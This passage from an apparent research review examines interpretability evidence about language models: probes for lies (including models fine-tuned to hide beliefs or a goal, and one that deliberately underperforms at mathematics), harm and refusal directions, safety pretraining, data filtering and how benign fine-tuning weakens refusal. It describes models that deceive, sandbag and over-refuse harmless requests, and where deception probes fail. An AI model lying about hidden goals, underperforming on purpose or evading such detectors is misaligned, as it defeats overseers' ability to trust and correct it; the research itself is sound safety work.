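The evidence covers only short, unambiguous facts that the model is asked to judge. We cannot tell whether the model is being honest from a direction for whether a statement is true alone. For that, the model would also have to represent how what it says relates to what it takes to be true.

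### Training probes to detect lies

Pretraining could plausibly teach a model to represent lying too. In stories and court reports, the reader often learns what happened before someone denies it, and a model that tracks the contradiction can better predict the text that follows. But most work on deception probes studies finished chat models, so it can't show when the representation formed. Running the same probes on pretraining checkpoints would give better evidence of the timing.

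How well probes detect deception may depend on the model. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to separate deceptive from non-deceptive arguments that models had written. Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters and 70% to 80% for those above 7 billion, while versions trained for reasoning exceeded 90%. The higher accuracy for reasoning models suggests that post-training matters, though these models may also write arguments that are easier to tell apart. The researchers also repeatedly removed the direction a probe used and trained another, and found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that carried information about deception. These directions could come from a dedicated representation of deception or from many separate cues.

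Researchers usually tell a model to be honest in some prompts and deceptive in others, then train a probe on its activations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that one such probe, the Apollo probe, caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a mistake in how the released code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the share of lies caught to 73.2%.

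A perfect score in a deception probe's training setting is weak evidence that the probe will work elsewhere. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, three of five deception probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 in their training setting, and the best scored 0.992 on another dataset where only the system prompt distinguished honest from deceptive samples. On role-play data, where the answers also differed, the best probe scored 0.706. The Apollo probe scores 0.964 on the same role-play data in the larger Llama-3.3-70B, so model size may explain part of the gap.

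### What the probes track instead of lying

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the cues that deception probes rely on. They had models answer questions both as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. A character who sincerely states a false belief is not an obvious liar. They nevertheless counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the default assistant says, since the user receives the same false information either way.

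The first test kept each answer's own system prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character. The second test placed both answers after the character's prompt, which removed this cue. The third test set truth against obedience. For example, when the model was told to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, the two answers were "(13)", which is true but disobedient, and "[11]", which is false but obedient. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

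| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements of simple facts | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| The answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Simple facts, plus instructions to answer falsely | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

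Scores far below 0.5 mean that a probe ranks the answers backwards. The first four probes evidently treat obedience as a sign of truth, probably because chat models have learned both to obey and to be honest. The last probe, which von Klinski and colleagues designed, avoids this because some of its training examples reward false answers. Its perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising, so its success with the characters is better evidence that it detects truth.

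Obedience can't be the whole explanation, because two of the probes do well with the characters despite failing the obedience test badly. One of these two was trained only on simple facts. The model's representation of what is true seems to stay fairly stable during role-play, whereas probes for lying often follow the character. These tests used single questions, and other work suggests that truth representations can shift during a long conversation.

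Wording causes similar problems. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied lies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. On these lies, a published probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916 without using the model's activations, because nearly all the lies were denials.

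A fairer test uses only replies that read "I do not know the answer." Llama gave this exact reply 78 times as a lie and 112 times honestly. At the model's middle layer, directions built from honest and deceptive role-play separated the lies from the honest replies no better than random directions did. Al Zami and colleagues then built a direction for knowledge. They put the same denial after 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and took the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets.

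This direction separated lies from honest replies with the same wording in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in a fourth. The data used to find it included no lies written by the model. In these cases, a probe may be detecting that the model knows the answer, which is weaker than a dedicated representation of lying. A reader who also sees the model's denial can then infer the lie.

### Lies that come from training

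When a model is told to lie, a probe can detect the instruction in the text instead of the lie itself. Cooney and colleagues removed this cue by fine-tuning 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide something. One version believes that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief, because they had found little evidence that earlier models of this kind held the beliefs they were supposed to lie about.

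They compared detection of these lies with detection of lies that the original models told when instructed to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
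| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The AUROC of 0.75 shows that the probes pick up some signal, but a threshold set on ordinary answers misses most of it. Fine-tuning is not the only cause, because the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions also did poorly when Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to produce the lies about gender. Only the "Did you lie?" probe did well on the prompted version, at 0.85, so its lower score on the trained lies is the best evidence that fine-tuning makes lies harder to detect. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because of how the researchers had selected those lies.

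Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of the same fine-tuned models and one of their own. Their training set has 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds, in which a statement usually contradicts something earlier in the text. Their most flexible probe, a small transformer, reads six layers across all the tokens of the final exchange. It separated false denials of a hidden goal from true ones with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models. The AUROC was just above 0.8 for two others and 0.63 for a model that deliberately fails at mathematics.

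More varied data therefore seem to help a lot. But asking each model whether it had been truthful and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe. For these models, the information the probe finds is also available from their answers.

What a model represents as true can also depend on the role it is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers and to deny doing so. Their probe caught 94% of these denials when the prompt described a business customer, with a 2% false alarm rate. When the prompt described a free user, for whom the model behaves normally, the same denial triggered the probe only 2% of the time. They suggest that in this role the model doesn't "believe" it has the goal. The mathematics model may be similar, since its AUROC rose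 to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because any lie the probe misses could be explained as a sincere statement.

Reinforcement learning can also lead models to lie, and it can reverse a truth probe's results without removing the information about truth from the model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a result in which the mean AUROC of probes across four models fell to 0.376 outside their training domain after reinforcement learning with checked answers, even though the training never targeted the probes. In its own experiments, truth probes trained only where the model was answering as instructed scored near zero in the final layer. Probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts scored 1.000, even on a model that had learned to answer falsely for reward. Truth was therefore still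 linearly decodable, but the probes trained only on compliant contexts had learned something that reversed when the model was deceptive.

Intent to deceive remains the least tested of the four notions. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately exclude it, so a true but misleading statement would count as honest in their data. Building a probe for intent would require pairs of statements that use the same true words for different purposes. For example, "I deleted nothing today" could be a plain answer from a model that has never deleted a file, or an evasion from one that deleted the file yesterday. Researchers would still have to show that the probe detects the purpose and not just the memory of the deletion.

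## Harm, and text that labels or explains it

Researchers use "harm" for at least three things. Harmful content is text that could itself do damage, such as a web page that celebrates a lynching. A harmful request asks for help with something dangerous, such as "How do I make a bomb?" Harm done to someone is an event that a text reports, such as a carer leaving an old man without food. A model could represent one of the three without the others, since a historian's account of a lynching reports harm but is not harmful content, and the question about the bomb mentions no victim. Most experiments in this area test requests or content. The care direction from the work on moral foundations comes closest to measuring harm done to someone.

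Raw web text contains all three, often without comment. Developers can add text that labels harm or explains why it is wrong, which might give a model a clearer representation of harm than raw text does.

### Harmful requests at 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3

Researchers traced directions for harmful requests through 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from random parameters to the finished assistant. The requests came from BeaverTails, a collection sorted by type of harm, and covered discrimination, drugs, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. To compute the direction for each type, they took the mean activation at layer 15 on up to 1,000 harmful requests and subtracted the mean on ordinary ones.

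AUROC was very high even near initialisation, when the model had learned almost nothing. A network with random parameters still gives each word its own vector. If one set of requests often contains "steal" and the other often contains "recipe", the two averages will differ, and the direction will work as a word list. Changing the test requests showed how much of the score came from such cues:

| Test requests | AUROC near initialisation |
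|---|---|
| New requests from the same two sources | About 0.9 or higher |
| The same requests in different vocabulary | 0.6 to 0.8 for some types of harm, still near 1 for violence and privacy |
| Harmful requests from other datasets, and harmless ones with the same sentence structure | Near chance |
| As above, with the harmless requests also rephrased | High again at some early checkpoints |

The third test, which is the most informative, uses the pairs that Wang and colleagues built by turning requests about bombs into requests about bread. AUROC started near 0.5 and rose fairly steadily during training, as expected if the model gradually learns to distinguish harmful requests. The fourth test shows that sentence structure can skew a probe's results as much as vocabulary can.

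The directions for the seven types of harm never merged. Violence, non-violent crime, drugs and financial crime stayed close together, and privacy stayed furthest away. These relationships changed little after the first few thousand steps. But the arrangement partly reflects shared words, because some of it was already present at step 0. All seven directions are also calculated by subtracting the same kind of ordinary request, which creates overlap even between unrelated concepts.

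The directions changed most between the base model and supervised fine-tuning, when the directions for privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to a general harm direction. The researchers also used directions from earlier checkpoints to steer the finished assistant. Without steering, it refused about 31% of a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. Directions from the earliest checkpoints made its answers incoherent or had no reliable effect. Those from about step 100,000 onwards changed the refusal rate modestly, and those from post-training changed it strongly.

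The early directions may still have worked when they formed. A model can keep a concept but move it to a different direction as training continues, and then the old direction will fail in the finished model. Steering each checkpoint with its own direction would be a fairer test. Refusal is also an imperfect measure, because models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. Still, the results support the view that ordinary pretraining gives a model some representation of harmful requests, and that fine-tuning then changes it considerably.

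### The four parts of Safety Pretraining

To find out whether labels and explanations add anything, developers have to put them in the pretraining text. Maini, Goyal and colleagues did this in *Safety Pretraining* (2025), using a four-part method on models with 1.7 billion parameters.

1. **Filtering.** Two classifiers score each web page from 0 (safe) to 5, and the higher score counts, so that the filter misses as little harmful text as possible.
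2. **Rephrasing.** A language model rewrites unsafe pages with context and explanation. For example, it turned a caption for a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The rewritten text amounts to about 100 billion tokens.
3. **Refusals with moral reasoning.** The most harmful pages, with scores of 4 or 5, become dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. A language model then turns these dialogues into educational articles, which Maini and colleagues call moral education.
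4. **Harmfulness tags.** In unsafe text, a special warning token appears at 5% of positions, chosen at random. It never appears in safe text.

The tags are also useful when the model writes. At each step, a search procedure called SafeBeam generates several possible continuations, checks the probability the model assigns to the warning token coming next after each one, and discards the half with the highest probabilities.

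Tags give the pretraining objective something it otherwise lacks, a direct reward for recognising harm. Before the first tag in a text, the best prediction for the tag is roughly

P(tag next) = 0.05 × P(unsafe | text so far)

In unsafe text, a tag appears every 20 tokens on average. If the opening words leave a 20% chance that the text is unsafe, the model should therefore give the tag a 1% probability of coming next. To get this right, it has to estimate how likely the text is to be unsafe. After the first tag, it can identify the text as unsafe from that tag alone, so training probably encourages it to judge the content itself mainly near the start of each text.

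### Safer behaviour, without a test of representations

Maini and colleagues measured how often each model complied with harmful requests. Right after standard safety tuning, all the models refused almost all of these requests. The researchers therefore fine-tuned them further on school mathematics problems, which tends to make models refuse less often, and tested them again.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
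|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Adding rephrased text | 33.6% |
| Adding refusals | 25.1% |
| Adding moral education | 20.0% |

The complete method, with tags, reached 8.4%. Moral education brought the smallest gain in the paper's figures, 5.1 percentage points compared with 10.2 for rephrasing and 8.5 for refusals, although Maini and colleagues say it brought the largest. The moral articles are rewritten versions of the refusal dialogues, so they may have added less because they came last. These results are good evidence that rewritten text makes refusals last longer, but weak evidence that moral explanation matters more than examples of refusing.

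The evidence for the tags has a similar problem. A model with tags in pretraining had a success rate of about 8%, while one with ordinary pretraining and tags only in fine-tuning had about 30%. The second model was apparently also trained without the rephrased text and the moral education, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tagging early.

These results are all about behaviour. Maini and colleagues say that the tags help a model form distinct internal representations of safe and unsafe text, but they support this with success rates rather than probes. A model could refuse more reliably because it has seen many more refusals, without representing harm any better.

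### Varying when the safety data arrive

Several of the same researchers later used probes. Sam and colleagues pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and varied when the rephrased text and refusals entered. One model received them from the start, one after 20% of the tokens (120 billion), one after 60% (360 billion), and one never, so that it trained only on safe text. They did this with and without tags. They then tested for harmful content by training linear probes to separate web texts that GPT-4o-mini had rated safe from those it had rated unsafe.

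Sam and colleagues report that without tags, starting earlier improved the separation only slightly. With tags, it improved the separation more, and the model that had tags from the start scored highest. The scores appear only in graphs. The trends were similar in the first and middle layers, but the separation was best in the last layer.

The better result with tags shows that the model learned its labels, but it doesn't show that the model understands harm better in a way that would carry over to unfamiliar cases. A model computes the score for each possible next token by multiplying the last layer's activation by a fixed vector for that token, so a model that has learned to predict the warning tag already contains something very like a linear probe for unsafe text. Sam and colleagues' probe also used the same kind of safety rating that had determined which texts received tags.

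The gain without tags is better evidence that explanatory text sharpens the representation, but it is small, and an earlier start also means more safety data in total. Sam and colleagues reply that their main effects did not simply grow with the amount of such data. This is a reasonable defence of their results on behaviour, but the probe scores did improve with an earlier start, so the amount of data could explain them. Sam and colleagues also report no word-only baseline, and the Olmo 3 results show how easily a harm probe's score can look good without that comparison.

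The timing that gave the best probe score differed from the timing that gave the safest behaviour under standard sampling. The base and instruction-tuned models were safest when the safety data began after 20% or 60% of pretraining. After further training on mathematics, the 20% start was safest. Including safety data from the start of pretraining was best for these models only with SafeBeam, which depends directly on the tags. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn more from explanations of harm once it has a general grasp of language, but they did not test this.

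### Six models that look alike until preference training

Models that behave alike can also differ in ways that appear only with more training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of an OLMo-2 1B checkpoint trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens of one kind: general web text, web text filtered differently, mathematics, synthetic educational text, safety text, or normative text about how AI models should behave. The safety text consists of harmful scenarios with unsafe draft replies, followed by criticism or revision of those drafts. All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals.

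After fine-tuning, the six models were almost the same in how often they refused, in general ability and in following instructions. Lu and colleagues then gave them all the same DPO training, on preference pairs that rewarded helpfulness. All six became less likely to refuse harmful requests, but by different amounts. The table shows the drop, in percentage points, on three sets of these requests.

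| Requests | No extra text | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The safety model started with slightly fewer refusals than the web model, so a higher starting point doesn't explain its smaller loss. Reinforcement learning on greatest common divisors gave a similar result. Both models learned the arithmetic equally well, but the web model's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety model's by 6.1. In a second model family, Pythia, DPO lowered the refusal rate by 25.3 points in the web model and 10.5 in the safety model.

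The normative text contained more refusal language than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so copying refusal phrases is a poor explanation for the protection the safety text gave. The safety text's criticism of concrete harmful examples may teach more than general principles do. But no copy of the model was trained on those examples without the criticism, so the experiment can't separate the effect of explaining harm from the effect of seeing it. Synthetic educational text also gave partial protection, though it has nothing to do with safety.

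The order of the training text mattered a great deal. Lu and colleagues trained two copies of a model on the same web text and the same safety text, in opposite orders. Refusals fell by an average of about 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 points when it came first. Sam and colleagues' finding that an early start can help may be compatible with this result, because their models kept receiving safety data until the end of pretraining. They did not test what happens when such data come early and then stop.

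The protection also shrank as the window became a smaller part of training. It was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens equaled about 1% of the earlier training, 3.0 points at 0.1%, and 0.5 points at 0.0125%, where the checkpoint had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. If the proportion is what matters, protecting a checkpoint trained that long might take about 40 billion tokens of safety text. The safety model also refused more harmless requests and lost 0.9 points of general ability. A separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were.

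Nobody has found the internal difference behind this. DPO changed the parameters of the web and safety models by nearly equal amounts, and a probe along the refusal direction did not cleanly separate the two models. Lu and colleagues did not probe for harmfulness, so the safety text could have changed how the model represents it.

### Whether to remove harmful text or keep it

If explaining harm helps, a model presumably needs to see some harmful text. Yet many developers remove such text from pretraining data. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out sexual content and sensitive personal data before training.

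The best argument for removal concerns dangerous knowledge. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and pretrained models from scratch. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering cut above-chance accuracy by a third, with no significant loss on harmless tests. Chen and colleagues object to tagging because the model still learns the harmful material, and an attacker might extract it.

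A model that never learned something is also harder to retrain for misuse. According to Rathi and Radford, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering the training data made a 6.9-billion-parameter model ten times as resistant to harmful fine-tuning as the best post-training safeguards did. In their own medical experiments, Rathi and Radford removed individual words from the training data. An attacker then needed 13 times as much medical text to restore the model's ability as when a finished model had been made to unlearn the subject.

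Still, the absolute amount of fine-tuning text needed to undo filtering can be tiny. In *DETER* (2026), the largest filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one on medical text after fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens. Training the model against the subject during pretraining raised this to 2.09 million tokens, which is only 0.01% of its pretraining text. Filtering therefore slows an attacker who can fine-tune the model, but not by much.

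The argument for keeping harmful text in training data is that it helps models judge what is harmful. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity, and in the 4chan experiment, adding it made toxicity easier to suppress. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, the model trained only on the safest text complied with more harmful requests than the model trained on raw text. The difference was only 5 points, and the safest text was also less varied, so lack of exposure to harm is not the only possible cause. The evidence on toxicity is stronger because it includes direct tests of recognition.

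Rathi and Radford's results give some support to both sides. After refusal training, the model whose training data had medical words removed refused medical questions well, but the model whose data had whole medical documents removed refused harmless general requests almost as often as medical ones. Removing text can therefore leave a model unable to distinguish requests it should refuse from those it should answer, depending on how developers remove it.

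Much of the disagreement over removing harmful text from training data comes from treating dangerous knowledge and abusive language as the same kind of harm. A model can refuse questions about nerve agents because the subject is unfamiliar, but recognising harassment depends on how words are used. Rathi and Radford make this argument about medicine and toxicity. Most of the evidence for removing harmful text comes from work on dangerous knowledge, while most of the evidence for keeping it comes from work on abusive text. A developer could reasonably remove weapons instructions and keep accounts of abuse, preferably with context.

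A compromise is to let the model read harmful text without training it to write any. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) proposes this. In its simplest version, the training loss is

L = −Σ (1 − lᵢ) log P(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where lᵢ is 1 for a high-risk token and 0 for any other. The high-risk tokens drop out of the sum, but they remain in the context for later ones. If a threat is followed by "she called the police", the model gets no reward for predicting the threat, but it does for using the threat to predict the call.

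Rathi and Radford tested the same operation on medical text and found it less effective than replacing the medical words with a blank marker. The model that could still read the words refused slightly fewer medical questions than an unfiltered model, and an attacker needed only about a quarter as much text to restore its medical ability. This counts against the compromise for dangerous knowledge. The result could well be different for cruelty or harassment, where the purpose of reading the text is to learn to recognise it.

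## Refusal and what post-training adds

A model can answer a request that it represents as harmful, or decline one that it represents as harmless, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. A stage of training can change how a model judges requests without changing which ones it declines, or the reverse. Olmo 3's directions for harmful requests began to form during pretraining, but developers supply most examples of refusing in post-training.

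### Where models represent harm and refusal

A chat model receives each request inside a template, a fixed set of tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template, just before the answer begins. Both activations can depend on the whole request, so they could carry the same information about it.

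Chat models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones, so researchers can't use typical requests to tell whether a model's activations represent harm or refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore studied the exceptions, which were harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They located one cluster of activations for refused harmful requests and another for accepted harmless ones, then checked which cluster each kind of exception was closer to.

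| Exception | Nearer cluster at the request's last token | Nearer cluster just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request that the model accepts | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless request that the model refuses | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The activation at the last token of the request reflects the request's content, while the activation at the last token before the answer reflects what the model is about to do. The first token yields a direction for harmfulness and the second a direction for refusal. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1.

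Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals doesn't show that they represent different things. Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which recognizing harm and refusing would produce opposite answers. They told the model that a user wants to make a cake and asked whether this could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. The unmodified model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

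The cake example alone is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because adding the direction may have had no effect. The same test with a bomb is more informative. The model answered "Certainly" without steering and "No" when the refusal direction was added, whereas a direction for harm should have made "Certainly" more likely. The refusal direction seems to favour words that usually express refusal, even when they mean that a bomb is harmless.

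A reader asked whether this counts as refusing, since a real refusal would decline to answer the question. Zhao and colleagues replied that the name describes what the direction does, and that it may act at a shallow level by producing refusal words. They also found that the harmfulness direction varies more across categories of risk than the refusal direction does. This makes sense if post-training teaches a model to respond to many kinds of harmful requests with the same few phrases. All of these models had finished post-training, so the results don't show when either representation formed.

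### The refusal direction before and after post-training

Du and colleagues, who found that the truth direction persists after post-training, ran a similar comparison for refusal. In the base model and two post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, they subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless requests from the mean on 128 harmful ones, at every layer and several token positions. For each model, they kept the direction that changed refusals most. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with those of the two post-trained models.

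They then added these directions while the models answered 100 harmless requests. The table shows how many replies opened with a phrase such as "I can't".

| Model | No steering | Its own direction | The base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1% | 59% | 59% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version transfers poorly. The Instruct model's results clearly support this, but the fine-tuned model's are mixed. The base direction made the fine-tuned model refuse harmless requests but had no effect on its refusals of harmful ones. The fine-tuned model also came from a separate project with its own data and is not an earlier stage of the Instruct model, so we can't infer the effect of preference training from the drop from 85% to 8%.

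The change may arise partly because the subtraction measures different things in the base and post-trained models. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so the difference between its two averages probably reflects the content of the requests more than refusal. The post-trained models refused at least 98%, so their difference also reflects preparation to refuse. The best layer and token can also differ between models, which would lower the cosine even if the models represented refusal similarly.

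Still, base models do refuse some harmful requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests, formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. On average, the base models refused 48% of them, while their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were not simply failing to answer.

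In two of the three families, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, the chat model's refusal direction also controlled refusal in the base model. Du and colleagues tested the reverse transfer, from base to chat, in the same two families and found that it worked poorly. These results can both be true because a direction from the base model mixes refusal with much else, while one from a model that nearly always refuses harmful requests is a fairly clean estimate of refusal. That cleaner direction will work in a base model that has learned some of the same behaviour.

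It is less clear that these base models learned to refuse from ordinary text. Web pages written after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 contain its refusals, and a base model can imitate them. The third family, LLaMA 1, was trained on older data. Its base model still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, and directions transferred less well between it and its chat version. Adding its own direction often made it say it didn't understand the request or couldn't help.

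One commenter on the post reported that Pythia-12B, which also has older training data, refused 13%. Others pointed out that Gemma 2's developers filtered unsafe text from its pretraining data and that Qwen2, the successor to one of the tested models, had instruction data in its pretraining. The safest reading is that pretraining can teach a model to predict that an assistant would refuse, and that how well it does so depends heavily on the corpus.

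*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) examined OLMo-2 1B, whose developers released a checkpoint for each training stage. The base model rarely refused. After supervised fine-tuning, the model had a working refusal direction, which stayed nearly the same after DPO and reinforcement learning.

### How refusal examples and objectives shape the direction

The arithmetic of fine-tuning helps to explain why a single direction can control so many refusals. Suppose a training example pairs a harmful request with a refusal whose first token is r. The loss for that token is −log p(r), and its gradient with respect to the final activation h is

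∇h = Σ pₖwₖ − wᵣ

Here pₖ is the probability the model gives token k, and wₖ is the vector it uses to score that token. Training moves h against the gradient, which is towards wᵣ and away from the vectors of tokens to which the model currently gives high probability. If nearly every refusal begins with "I", training pushes h towards the same vector for requests about drugs, fraud and violence.

Labunets calculated how one training step on a refusal would change the activations of the finished OLMo-2 1B. At layer 7, the main axis of these changes had an average overlap of 0.56 with the refusal direction across seven sets of requests, compared with about 0.02 for a random direction. The calculation shows that refusal training pushes activations partly along the refusal direction, but it doesn't show how training first produced that direction.

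In a further experiment, Labunets fine-tuned copies of the model on 40 ordinary chemistry questions paired with refusals. He varied the number of different first words in the refusals from 1 to 16 and trained a separate copy for each number. When the first words were more varied, the difference between refused requests and harmless ones spread over more directions. The wording of refusals in training therefore affects how a model represents refusal, even when the refused questions are harmless.

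On this account, post-training need not do much to improve the model's judgement of harm. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, report that a layer's attention detects that a request is harmful, while its multi-layer perceptron writes the refusal into the residual stream, mainly in late layers and as the answer begins. Post-training made the perceptrons write refusals more strongly but did not systematically make harmfulness easier to decode.

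The training objective matters as well. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse harmful requests, using three methods: imitating example answers, imitating answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a preference method that compares chosen and rejected responses. They tested the models on 420 harmful requests, many of them disguised, and 250 harmless requests that look dangerous. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded and the share of harmless ones that the model refused.

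| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful succeeded | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless refused | Gemma-2-9B, harmful succeeded | Gemma-2-9B, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 65.5% | 6.0% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Imitation | 34.3% | 59.6% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Imitation with reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | 1.2% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |

Plain imitation gave the worst combination of wrongful refusals and harmful answers. The Llama model trained this way refused more than half of the harmless requests and still answered a third of the harmful ones, which suggests it learned to refuse without tying refusal closely to harm. Gemma benefited most from reasoning, refusing almost no harmless requests and answering few harmful ones. The third model, Qwen3-8B, also refused the most harmless requests after plain imitation, at 62.4%.

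In all three models, each kind of training moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those produced by the other objectives. The directions from imitation and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the separation between harmful and harmless requests, relative to the size of the activations, peaked in the later middle layers after imitation or ORPO but rose gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

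Nguyen and colleagues attribute these differences to the training objective, since they kept the base models and training settings the same. The evidence is strongest for the comparison between the two kinds of imitation, which used the same 20,000 prompts, though the version with added reasoning also trained on more text about safety. ORPO needs pairs of responses, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts, and part of its effect may come from the data.

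A training objective can also bring out differences that were already in the model, as DPO did with the six copies of OLMo-2 1B that Lu and colleagues trained. The ratio of the variation in refusal between copies to the variation between repeated runs of the same copy rose from 3.3 before DPO to 16.4 after it.

### What changes when refusal weakens

Developers often fine-tune a chat model on a customer's data, and this can make it refuse less even when nothing in the data concerns harm. The model may have become worse at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests, or it may distinguish them as well as before but refuse less anyway. These problems would need different fixes, and the refusal rate alone isn't enough to tell which one occurred.

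Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Of the five harmless datasets they used, three contained general or coding instructions, one contained school mathematics and one contained medical exam questions. They trained only a small set of added parameters for 120 of the versions and the whole model for the other 18. Two other language models judged the answers to harmful requests. The share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 versions, which Cao and colleagues count as weakened refusal. Nearly all of these versions were trained on the instruction data.

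Before any fine-tuning, they trained linear probes on each chat model to separate 432 harmful requests from 432 harmless ones. They fitted separate probes for the request's last token and the last token before the answer, the two positions Zhao and colleagues had compared. They then froze the probes and applied them to the fine-tuned versions, using 288 new requests of each kind.

A frozen probe tests whether the original direction still separates harmful from harmless requests. A new probe trained on each version of the model could find a different direction that separates them. That would show that harmfulness is still decodable, but it could hide a change in how the model represents it.

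AUROC was close to 1 almost everywhere, so Cao and colleagues also measured how far apart the two groups of scores were:

d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / standard deviation within the groups

Retention is d′ after fine-tuning divided by d′ before. Suppose the two groups' means start 10 units apart with a standard deviation of 1. If fine-tuning cuts the gap to 5.3 and raises the standard deviation to 1.3, d′ falls from 10 to 4.1 and retention is 0.41. The two groups still barely overlap, so AUROC hardly changes. In models with weakened refusal, Cao and colleagues found roughly these changes just before the answer. The typical gap fell to 53% of its original size and the spread grew by 30%.

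| Measure | Request's last token | Last token before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest AUROC in any version | 0.9987 | 0.981 |
| Median retention where refusal held | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Median retention where refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Harmful requests below the original threshold, where refusal weakened | At most 3% | Median 39% |
| Rank correlation between retention and the rise in harmful answers | 0.16 | −0.87 |

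At the end of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests about as well in every fine-tuned version as in the original model, including a version of Ministral-8B that answered 91.7% of the harmful requests. Just before the answer, the representations of harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while those of harmless requests stayed where they were. Versions with a larger rise in harmful answers nearly always kept less separation at that point (rank correlation −0.87). In all eight models, every version with weakened refusal kept less separation there than every version that still refused.

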